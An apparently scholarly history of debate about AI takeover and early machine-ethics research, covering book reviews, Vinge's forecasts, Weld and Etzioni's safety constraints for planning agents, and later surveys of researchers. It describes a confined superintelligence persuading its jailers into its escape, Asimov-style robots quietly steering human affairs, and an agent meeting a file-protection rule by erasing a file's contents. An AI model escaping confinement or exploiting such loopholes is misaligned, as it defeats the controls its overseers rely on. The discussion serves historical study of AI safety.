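John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had tunnel vision. They said he saw technologies racing ahead but left out the societies that shape them, although public resistance had recently slowed the spread of genetically modified food. Kurzweil accepted many of the dangers but argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, and he favoured giving up only narrowly defined projects. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote that software was improving far more slowly than hardware and that large programs remained brittle. Brown and Duguid were right about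 genetically modified food, which shoppers could see and refuse, but it is less clear how the public would notice or refuse a program running inside a company.

### The books of 2013, 2014 and 2025

In 2013 the documentary maker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, whose title echoes Good. Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, reviewed it on Scientific American's blog network. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. By then the people who worried about takeover had their own organisations and could review each other's books. Baum still described them as a small circle and wrote that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover.

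Durant and Donaldson had asked why a machine would bother to take over, and Baum's summary contains the answer that Warwick had needed. A superintelligent machine told to win at chess may convert the galaxy into a computer for calculating moves. It would not need a will to survive or a grudge against people, because the order to win would be reason enough. Wiener had made the same point with his bottle factory, but Warwick had written about slavery and farming instead.

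Baum also differed from Kling on the effect of economic pressure. In 1999 Kling had used the demands of industry as a reason to doubt that anyone would build general intelligence. In Barrat's book, economic and military pressure pushes AI forward, and Baum worried about how to restrain it. He suggested a ban on high-frequency trading as a possible start, in the same market where Warwick had seen the greatest threat. Medvedev and Aldasheva had found reassurance in the hope of fighting machines once they were out of control, but Baum dismissed it as good cinema. His main criticism was that Barrat gave only about half a chapter to what anyone could do. He was not sure Barrat was right, but thought even a small chance that he was deserved more attention than it got.

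The risk from AI got far more attention in 2014. In May the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in the *Independent* that creating AI might be the last event in human history. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed that summer. The businessman Elon Musk recommended it to his followers and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and the book became a best-seller.

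It also drew a review in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, where Ernest Davis of New York University repeated two of the objections to Warwick more carefully. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that a great deal of it would make a machine nearly omnipotent. He also thought Bostrom had made the ethical problem too hard. Davis proposed choosing some admirable dead people, having the machine learn their views from their biographies, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The suggestion is clever and might work if the machine already did what people told it to, but Bostrom worried that a machine could understand such an instruction perfectly and still pursue something else.

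Ridicule also continued. *Countering singularity sensationalism* (Siegel, 2015) reproduces the opening of Ken Goldberg's *Nature* review of three other books on people and robots. Goldberg, a roboticist, compared the fear of superhuman AI with the "yellow peril", the racist panic about Chinese workers in the 19th-century United States. The comparison is not evidence that the fear is mistaken, but Goldberg also argued that progress in AI was far less steady than some people claimed. Still, nobody could now treat the warning as the eccentricity of someone who did not speak for the field, as Colton had treated Warwick's, because Russell was a co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

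In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry endorsed the book, and it reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. Reviews were mixed. David Shariatmadari praised its clarity in the *Guardian* but found its conclusions hard to swallow. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*. In *New Scientist*, where Braben had dismissed Warwick 28 years earlier, Jacob Aron judged the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

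Kling's objection no longer applied, because several of the world's richest companies had announced that they were trying to build general intelligence. Donaldson's confidence that builders would control a machine's desires had become the central point of dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that because companies grow an AI through training rather than designing it part by part, it may end up wanting something its makers never intended. They compared this to evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, but they now sweeten their drinks with chemicals that supply none.

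Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, did not think they had shown that a sudden leap in AI's abilities was likely. Their case relied on such a leap, after which nothing researchers had learned from weaker systems would protect them. If AI improves gradually, engineers can find out what goals their machines have while the machines are still too weak to do much about them. Few of Warwick's reviewers had been in a position to raise this point. McCluskey's reply to Hall applies here too, since gradual progress can still end with machines far stronger than people. Collier's objection is still better than any that Braben or Durant made, partly because she could discuss AI systems that existed.

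Other critics repeated Andrew and Kling's complaint about more ordinary dangers. Adam Becker argued in the *Atlantic* that talk of superintelligence flattered the AI companies and drew attention away from the harm they were already doing. Such talk could do both even if the danger were real, so this argument is more about priorities than about whether machines will take over.

Yudkowsky no longer wanted people to share Warwick's enthusiasm. He and Soares called for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with military force as a last resort against any country that broke it. Warwick's publisher had advertised his book as a call for a treaty too.

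## What AI researchers published on the question in the 1990s

Between 1987 and 2002, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists published at least a dozen articles on how to make machines behave well, or on what would happen if machines became cleverer than people. In 2000, Hall therefore exaggerated in writing that there had been virtually no research in machine ethics, as did Colton in saying that AI researchers did not make predictions about the long-term future of their field. Most of the articles were essays, but in 1994 two researchers at the University of Washington published an algorithm that lets a program carry out an order without doing certain kinds of harm.

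### Rules for well-behaved machines

Later writers often credit the phrase "machine ethics" to the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop, who used it in "A Question of Responsibility", a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines would embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers meant them to. For example, a programmer who tells a bank's software to minimize unpaid loans has decided that turning away ten honest borrowers is better than trusting one bad one, even if she never thought of it as a moral question. Waldrop wanted people to think about such values explicitly, and suggested that they might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's laws. He also thought the effort would teach people about themselves, because they would have to explain right and wrong from the beginning to a computer with no knowledge of human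 life.

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, made a start on a theory of robot ethics in "Towards the Ethical Robot", which he presented at a workshop in 1991 and published in 1995. He thought Asimov's laws were suitable for slaves, and he wanted robots that behaved more like ethical people. He went through the main kinds of moral theory and asked what a robot would need in order to follow each one.

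If the theory judges actions by their consequences, the robot has to predict how each possible action will affect each person, multiply each effect by the weight the theory gives that person, and add up the results. A utilitarian robot gives everyone the same weight, an egoist counts only itself, and an altruist counts everyone except itself. Suppose one action is worth 5 to the robot and −3 to each of two people, while another is worth −1 to the robot and 1 to each of the two people. The egoist picks the first action, and the other two robots pick the second. The arithmetic is easy, but Gips had no way to give a robot the predictions or a scale for measuring the effects.

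In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems consultant, asked whether a set of rules could reliably control machines that act partly on their own. He treated Asimov's stories as tests of an engineering design. He published the study in two parts in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society.

Clarke found many ways for the rules to fail. In one story, a robot obeys an order to add a chemical to a glass of milk, a second robot serves the milk, and the drinker dies. Neither robot knew it was doing harm, so the rule against harming people covers only harm that the robot can foresee. Whoever defines "human" for the robots can also exclude some people from the rule's protection. Clarke also worried that the rules would be hard to change later. A robot's values would probably be scattered throughout its software, so a future society might inherit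 millions of robots with 20th-century values and be unable to replace them.

Clarke tried to repair Asimov's laws by adding others that the stories seemed to assume. Robots would have to obey robot supervisors, for example, and refuse to help build any robot that was not subject to the laws. He admitted that even this longer list would not always work.

Clarke also observed that the kind of robot takeover in Asimov's later novels needs no force. The robots adopt a higher law that requires them to protect humanity as a whole, decide that they are best qualified to apply it, and begin to steer human affairs. People become comfortable and stagnant.

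Clarke concluded that it is not possible to constrain robots reliably "by devising and applying a set of rules". His evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. Asimov based his plots on failures of his laws of robotics, so his fiction illustrates many ways in which rules might go wrong, but not how often they would. Clarke did show that a few sentences of ordinary English are not enough. He wanted professional societies to revise their codes of ethics, and legislators to settle in advance who would be liable when a machine hurt someone.

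### Vinge and Minsky on superhuman machines

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, addressed takeover directly in a paper he gave in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

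Vinge saw several ways this might happen. Engineers might build a superhuman computer, or a large network might become superhuman together with its users. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge noted that all but the last depend largely on better hardware, and he based his date largely on its steady progress. His forecast therefore has the same weakness as Moravec's, since a fast computer still needs the right program.

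Vinge's discussion of safeguards is better than his prediction of a date. He first considered confining the machine so that it could only answer questions. To show why this would fail, he asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than they did. A prisoner would have a year to plan for every 32 seconds the jailer experienced, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of advice that helped the jailer but also led to the prisoner's escape. He then considered building in rules like Asimov's. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so people competing with each other would prefer more dangerous machines.

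Vinge made this argument about competition four years before Warwick did in *March of the Machines*. He concluded that nobody could prevent the change, but that people could make some bad outcomes less likely by choosing its starting conditions. He favoured research on connecting people to computers, as Warwick later did.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was more cheerful. "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", his October 1994 article in *Scientific American*, answered "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies and eventually their brains. He did not think the brain's memory would be a serious obstacle. Experiments suggested that people store no more than about two bits a second, so someone learning at that rate for 12 hours a day would accumulate about 3 billion bits in 100 years, less than a compact disc holds. The estimate covers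 what a person can recall in a test, but leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle and everything the brain needs to use a memory.

Minsky was a far more eminent AI researcher than Warwick, and he had publicly endorsed the idea that machines would succeed people. But neither he nor Vinge gave other researchers a method to try or a result to check.

Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime argued in *Just Another Artifact*, a 1998 conference paper, that people have exaggerated hopes and fears about AI because they wrongly identify with machines. They proposed that experience with real AI systems would correct this and let people attend to real threats, including the misuse of AI. This is a good reply to Minsky, who called robots our children, but a poor one to Wiener, whose example of a bottle factory doesn't depend on anyone identifying with a machine.

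### Weld and Etzioni's call to arms

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni worked on "softbots", programs that carry out errands on a computer as a robot might in a house. In the summer of 1994 they presented *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", at the main American AI conference. They warned that society would reject such agents unless their makers had a credible way to make them safe (Weld and Etzioni, 1994).

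In one of their examples, a softbot ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable documents without copying them to tape. In another, a robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy road. Both machines follow their orders and have no goals of their own. They cause harm because the orders mentioned only what the person wanted done, not everything the person assumed would stay as it was.

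The researchers first considered scoring every possible state of the world and having the agent choose the plan with the best score. They rejected this because the agent might have to examine every plan to find the best one. They also rejected asking the agent to prove that each action was harmless, which would take far too much computing. Instead, they gave the agent a list of constraints, so it could stop at the first plan that achieved the goal and broke none of them.

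They built this into a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. Each action comes with a list of its effects. Their strongest constraint is called *dont-disturb*. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and let *W*₁ to *Wₙ* be the states after each of the plan's *n* actions. A plan obeys *dont-disturb*(*C*) if, for every object to which the condition *C* applies,

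if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is also true in every state from *W*₁ to *Wₙ*.

The agent therefore has to avoid causing new violations but need not repair old ones. If the condition is that a user's files are private, and one of them is already public, the agent may leave it public. Constraints that demand a particular state of affairs may contradict each other, and no algorithm can detect this in every case. *Dont-disturb* constraints avoid this problem because an agent can always satisfy any number of them by doing nothing.

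### The file example, step by step

To protect files, Weld and Etzioni wrote the constraint

*dont-disturb*(*written.to.tape*(*f*) ∨ *isa*(*f*, *file*)),

where ∨ means "or". In other words, anything that is now a file must either have a copy on tape or go on being a file. Suppose the disk is at 91 per cent and the planner considers deleting a document called paper.tex.

1. The planner looks up the effects of deletion, and finds that paper.tex will no longer be a file.
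2. It compares this effect with the constraint. Deletion makes the second half of "on tape or still a file" false, so the whole condition is false unless the first half is true. The comparison therefore yields the exact circumstance in which deletion does harm, which is that paper.tex has no copy on tape.
3. It checks whether the bad effect was already true at the start, in which case the action changes nothing. Weld and Etzioni call this disavowal. It doesn't apply here, because paper.tex exists.
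4. It checks whether the action has the bad effect only under some condition that it could prevent, which they call confrontation. Shutting down a computer, for example, loses work only if a document is open, so an agent can close the document first. But deleting a file always removes it.
5. It tries to make the other half of the constraint true, which they call evasion. Here this means copying paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
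6. If it can't do that, it refuses to use the action and looks for another way to free up space. If there isn't one, it does not carry out the order.

The comparison in step 2 is quick. Its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint, so checking an action with ten effects against a constraint with five terms takes about 50 comparisons. The researchers could not say how the constraints would affect the search as a whole. Ruling out actions leaves fewer plans to examine, but the planner may have to search much further for an acceptable one, and may never finish.

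### Cleaning up afterwards

*Dont-disturb* is too strict for many purposes. An agent that has to print a compressed file must first uncompress it, and a person would object only if the agent left it uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni therefore added a weaker constraint, *restore*. If *C* is true at the start, it must also be true in the final state, *Wₙ*, unless the goal requires *C* to be false.

| | *Dont-disturb* | *Restore* |
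|---|---|---|
| When must the condition hold? | After every action | When the plan is finished |
| What if it conflicts with an order? | The constraint wins | The order wins |
| Example | Never delete a file that has no copy on tape | Compress again any file that the agent has uncompressed |

The agent first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then goes through the plan's actions, adds a new goal for each mess they would make, and tries to extend the plan to meet these goals. For the printing job, the resulting plan is to uncompress the file, print it, and compress it again. If the agent can't clean up one mess, it moves on to the next. It also has to check whether the cleaning makes new messes, because wiping crumbs off a counter may put them on a clean floor.

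This method can fail when one way of reaching the goal makes a permanent mess and another makes none. The agent ignores tidiness when it chooses between them, so it may pick the first and then be unable to clean up. Weld and Etzioni knew this, but said it had not happened in the cases they had investigated. They thought this was because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse. The problem would be much more serious for a robot that demolishes buildings.

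### What the two researchers left unsolved

Weld and Etzioni assumed that their planner has all the relevant information about its world, that only its own actions change that world, and that every action does exactly what it should. These assumptions do not hold on real computers, where a tape may be unreadable or a colleague may wipe it an hour later. Weld and Etzioni described weakening the assumptions as their most important remaining task.

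They also had no good way to handle actions that do a little harm for a good reason. To make an omelette you have to break some eggs, as they put it, and the question is how many. An agent could try to break as few as possible, but it might again have to compare every plan.

Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints to cover harm done by others, but expected problems. An agent that tidied up after its user might start while the user was still working, and an agent that guarded against all danger might spend all its time looking for danger and never do any work. Their own method conflicts with this part of Asimov's law because it assumes that doing nothing is always safe.

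The file example has another problem. The agent could erase the contents of paper.tex instead of deleting the file. An empty file is still a file and takes up almost no space, so the plan would achieve the goal and satisfy the constraint, but destroy the paper. Someone could add a constraint to protect the contents of files, but only after thinking of the problem, and Wiener had objected to fail-safe devices on the same ground in 1964.

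Weld and Etzioni set out to show what kinds of technical problem Asimov's law raised, and they succeeded. They did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm. In 2016, a group led by Dario Amodei included "negative side effects" in a list of practical research problems in AI safety, using examples of household robots that knock things over while doing their jobs. Like Weld and Etzioni, later researchers on the problem often compared the world after an action with the world before it, or with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

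### A page or so in the textbook

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard textbook. The book has more than 900 pages and discusses the success of AI in little more than one, in a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" at the end of the last chapter.

Russell and Norvig began with a scene from David Lodge's novel *Small World* in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right. None of the theorists seems to have considered the question. Russell and Norvig said that asking AI researchers what would happen if they succeeded could cause similar confusion.

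They then turned mostly to the law. They asked who was to blame if a doctor followed a medical program's unreasonable advice, and who owed the money if a software agent ran up debts on someone's behalf. They cited Weld and Etzioni's paper as progress on keeping agents from damaging other people's files. They mentioned robots that might meet people as apparent equals only after this, and associated the subject with science fiction.

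The authors raised the question themselves and thought it odd that others had not, so this doesn't look like a taboo. But their book taught students in detail how to build a planner, while its discussion of the consequences of success took only a few minutes to read. In the second edition, in 2003, they added a section on the ethics and risks of AI, including the possibility that its success might mean the end of the human race.

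### Who answered the call

Weld and Etzioni's planner did not learn, so it could not become dangerous by changing. In 2000 Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, extended their call for safe agents to agents that learn. Her paper *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes agents that check their behaviour after every change they make to themselves.

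Her agents follow plans made up of a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. In one of her examples, a rover on another planet collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander. A program called a model checker checks every situation a plan can lead to and reports any that would break a rule, such as never deleting a user's file. This works well for small plans, but the number of situations grows very fast as agents are added. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, and ten would have about 34 quadrillion.

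Gordon found that some changes to an agent's plan need no check. If an agent removes a move from its plan, a rule against some event still holds, because every remaining course of action was in the old plan, which never led to that event. Adding a move is riskier, and she wrote faster checks that look only at the parts of the plan the change might affect. On plans with 45 states, the ordinary check of one kind of rule took an average of 48 minutes, and her fastest took about six millionths of a second. However, half of the fast check's predictions on those plans were false alarms. She thought this acceptable because an agent could try a long series of changes in the time one ordinary check would take.

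Gordon's work is a partial answer to de Garis, who had argued in 1989 that nobody could trust a machine that experiments on itself. Her agents keep a change only if it passes a check against rules that stay fixed. But the method works only if the plan is small enough to search and somebody has already written the rule correctly. She concluded that "much more remains to be done" on how to turn Asimov's laws into such rules.

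David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, at the University of Southern California, replied to the call a year later. They worked with software assistants that managed people's schedules and had to decide when to act and when to ask. An earlier version had once postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) let users forbid or require certain kinds of behaviour. Their agents used a standard method to calculate which action would give the best result on average, so they did not need to assume a perfectly predictable world, as the 1994 work had. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm obeyed the constraints, and tried it in daily use.

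Weld and Etzioni's paper received only two replies in seven years, each of which removed one of its limitations. Research programmes begin this way, but the replies came from people at different institutions, and none of the researchers involved founded a laboratory or a regular meeting on the subject.

Philosophers were working on machine morality separately. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" in the Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence. They considered a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine about morality and tries to tell which is which. A machine might fail this test by being recognizably better than the person, so they suggested asking the judge which of the two behaved less morally. But people may not want to settle for machines that are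 only as moral as the average human.

They wrote that building machines able to assess the effects of their actions on sentient beings might ultimately be the most important task facing AI designers. This statement, in an academic journal, is as strong as any in the popular books. Unlike most of the earlier articles, the paper led to more work, including *Moral Machines*, which Allen wrote with Wallach. It appeared five years before the first symposium on machine ethics.

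The two lines of work had little contact. Weld and Etzioni cited neither Danielson nor Wiener, whose problem they were working on. They didn't cite Clarke either, but his study had come out only a few months before. Pynadath and Tambe cited Asimov, Gordon, and Weld and Etzioni, but none of the philosophers. The engineers had methods for making a program obey a constraint but had thought less than the philosophers about which constraints would be worth obeying. The short series of connected engineering papers and the handful of essays published in the 1990s did not form a field.

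### Work that a search would miss

Someone who searches academic databases will miss the places where takeover got the most discussion. Enthusiasts argued about Vinge's forecast on mailing lists and web pages for much of the decade. In one debate, a contributor objected to the common claim that people could predict nothing about minds far more intelligent than their own. The contributor pointed out that animals understand little of what humans think but predict enough of what humans do to stay alive. Few academics would have seen this argument or known how to cite it. A database search could also easily miss work that first appeared online, such as the texts by de Garis, Hall and Yudkowsky.

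Relevant technical work went by other names, so a search for "AI safety" would miss it. Weld and Etzioni found forerunners of their two constraints in research on "goal conflict" and "clean up plans", and Gordon discussed "social laws" for software agents.

The largest omission is software safety, which the engineer Nancy Leveson had surveyed in 1986. In July 1993, five months before Clarke's first part, *Computer* published her and Clark Turner's investigation of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software had contributed to massive overdoses in six patients. Gordon mentioned another case, a system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes, in which a model checker caught an error that would have made the shaking worse.

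People in this field had funding, methods and real accidents to study, and they were trying to keep computers from hurting people, but the machines they worried about were not intelligent. At the end of their paper, Weld and Etzioni asked how the safety of agents related to the safety of software in general, but they did not answer the question.

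## What counts of press coverage and surveys of researchers show

A list of books and papers can't show how much attention a subject received overall or what ordinary AI researchers thought of it, so this section uses counts of press coverage and surveys of researchers. A study of the *New York Times* found that its AI coverage was lowest in 1995 and began to rise in late 2009. Polls show that many researchers took the risk of a takeover seriously in 1972 and again after 2016, but the main polls don't cover the 1990s.

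### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched the more than 3 million articles the newspaper had published since January 1986 and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", about 8,500 in all. For each paragraph, they paid three people online 15 cents each to rate its relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and to tick any of 15 hopes and concerns they found in it. One of the concerns was that humans would lose control of powerful AI.

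An article counted as mentioning AI if at least one of its paragraphs had an average relevance score above the middle of the scale. The researchers divided each year's total by the number of articles the newspaper printed that year and published the results as graphs.

The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after the AI winter began in 1987 and was lowest in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Warwick's *March of the Machines* appeared two years after the low point and 12 years before the rise. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out almost five years after the rise began, so it may have contributed to the rise but can't have started it.

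Fast and Horvitz said the cause of the rise was unclear, but noted that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so some of the coverage he counted may have been publicity for his own work.

Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. In 1988 the newspaper's articles on AI were more likely than in any other year to express worry that the field was making too little progress.

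The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Because AI coverage was growing too, readers would have met this fear even more often than that figure suggests. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a year that mention AI, and two of them raise the fear. If the number of AI articles and the share that raise the fear both tripled, 18 articles a year would raise it, nine times as many as before, while the other 282 would not mention it.

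The figures for this fear are good enough to compare the 1980s with the 2010s, but too rough to show changes from one year to the next, such as whether people became more afraid after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The raters found only 231 mentions in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average, and presumably fewer than that in the mid-1990s. Some of these are probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if even one of the three raters had ticked it. When they tested this rule on mentions of military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two ticks removed all the wrong labels but also lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases. If the one-tick rule has the same error rate for the fear of losing control, about 44 of the 231 mentions don't belong there.

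The newspaper's subject headings suggest that the link between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. Chess stood out in the late 1990s, and "doomsday" between 2010 and 2015. A heading needed only two AI articles to qualify for the researchers' list, so "doomsday" may reflect very few stories.

### What a newspaper count misses

The count covers only one American newspaper, the *New York Times*, so it leaves out the stories about Warwick in the *Independent* and the *Guardian*. Warwick was mainly a British celebrity, and those stories were among the most prominent coverage of machine takeover in the 1990s.

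Changes in vocabulary are a bigger problem. Fast and Horvitz also searched the newspaper's short summaries of its articles from 1956 to 1986 and found 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977. The search missed the newspaper's 1958 report on the perceptron, which is about AI by any sensible definition, because journalists did not yet use the term.

By the 1990s some researchers had stopped using the term "artificial intelligence", and journalists who wrote about their "expert systems" or "neural networks" may have left it out too. Changes in wording could therefore account for part of the fall to 1995 and, as the term came back into fashion, part of the later rise. They probably don't explain most of either change, since the AI companies of the 1980s did collapse and speech recognition did improve.

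People also learn about AI from sources other than newspapers. In a poll mentioned in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), 58 per cent of respondents said they got information about it from films, television and social media. In another poll, from 2016, only 19 per cent had seen none of a list of films about AI that included *The Terminator*. Its sequel was one of the most popular films of 1991, so millions of people saw a story about machines trying to exterminate humanity in the years when the *New York Times* was covering AI less. Fast and Horvitz checked their result against comments on Reddit, where the fear of losing control followed the same trend, but those comments date from 2010 to 2015.

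Their series stops in 2016. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a later study that compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The study found that coverage increased and became more negative after the launch. It used a different measure, an "AI anxiety index", so its results can't be added directly to the earlier graph.

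### Why citations are a poor substitute

One could instead count how often later papers cite Warwick, Hall, Wallach and Allen, or Bostrom. This would measure scholarly attention, which counts of press coverage can't, but a high count doesn't mean that readers agreed. Whitby's two articles of 2000 attacked Warwick's forecast, but in a citation index they would count the same as two by admirers. A low count can mislead too. For example, Hall apparently left out Danielson's book only because he hadn't heard of it.

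Comparisons between decades are harder still because the number of AI papers has grown so much. Suppose 5 of the 5,000 papers published in one year cite a book, and 20 years later 50 of 50,000 cite another. The second book has ten times the citations, but the same share of papers cite it. Bostrom published when AI research was growing fast, so *Superintelligence* would have collected far more citations than *March of the Machines* even if researchers had found the two books equally interesting. Counting papers on "AI safety" by year has the same problem, and is also unreliable for the 1990s because hardly anybody used that name then.

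### A poll from 1972

Donald Michie, of the Department of Machine Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported on a 1972 poll in his *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). The participants were 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to his field.

One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not print the exact question or report how many people skipped it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, adds in *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

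Most of these researchers expected AI's success to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. They were split fairly evenly between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years, and later than that. A researcher could consistently think that AI would be good for culture and that it might one day take over, especially if, like Moravec later, he didn't think a takeover would be so bad.

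Michie also described a meeting that the Rockefeller Foundation sponsored at Lake Como, Italy, in June 1972. The meeting's papers survive in the foundation's archive, according to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), a history of how researchers in the 1970s viewed their social responsibilities. The participants expected computer networks eventually to run a city's telephones, electricity, police, banks and hospitals, and to make plans and decisions for themselves. They saw a danger that people would depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control.

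This is Butler's takeover by dependence, but the group also suggested responses to it, which were procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and software to teach people how the systems they used worked. Michie called the meeting an early stage of a study he expected to last several years. Muehlhauser's timeline omits the meeting and the poll, so it understates how much happened in the years after Good's 1970 appeal.

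### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts has run four large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which makes the results easier to compare. The numbers of respondents below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the latest results by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

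| Survey | Respondents | Year by which researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

In a 2023 survey, researchers estimated the probability of progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates.

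AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to this question had doubled to 10 per cent, according to Portfolio, but the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. The median probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 of 101 researchers answer 5 per cent and the other 50 answer 10 per cent, the median is 5 per cent, but it becomes 10 per cent if just one of the 51 switches to 10.

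The wording of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four slightly different ways. The median answer was already 10 per cent for one version and was 5 per cent for the other three. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on that survey, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question. In 2024 the figure was 51 per cent across three versions combined, which is at the top of the 2023 range.

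These differences are small compared with the effect of wording on forecasts of when machines would match people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that two ways of asking about this produced median dates 69 years apart. The estimates of danger are more consistent, but that doesn't make them accurate, and there are no past machine takeovers to check them against.

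The respondents also disagreed with each other. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of them in 2024 put the danger at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. But about half of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a risk at which no engineer would call a bridge safe, so Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is too strong.

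### Who replied

The most serious doubt about the surveys is whether the people who replied were typical. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent the year before. Leaving out people it had invited by mistake reduced the number of replies to 1,580. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey.

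In 2024, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. If these worried researchers had been twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would still have made up about 34 per cent of everyone invited. The bias could also run the other way. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thought its sample probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

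At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question as in the 2023 survey and got very different answers. The average before the event began was 50.5 per cent. The main reason for the difference is probably that the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

Even researchers who acknowledge the danger may not think about it much. In another study, mentioned in Portfolio, only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) as their main concern. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought false information made with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Seventy-two per cent wanted more research on AI safety, which suggests that they thought the subject was still neglected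 in December 2024.

### Across the 1990s

The polls from 1972 and 2016 are 44 years apart. Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, which narrows the gap to 40 years. Their survey is the oldest of the major ones listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. But that list omits Michie's poll, so a forgotten poll from the 1990s may also be missing from it.

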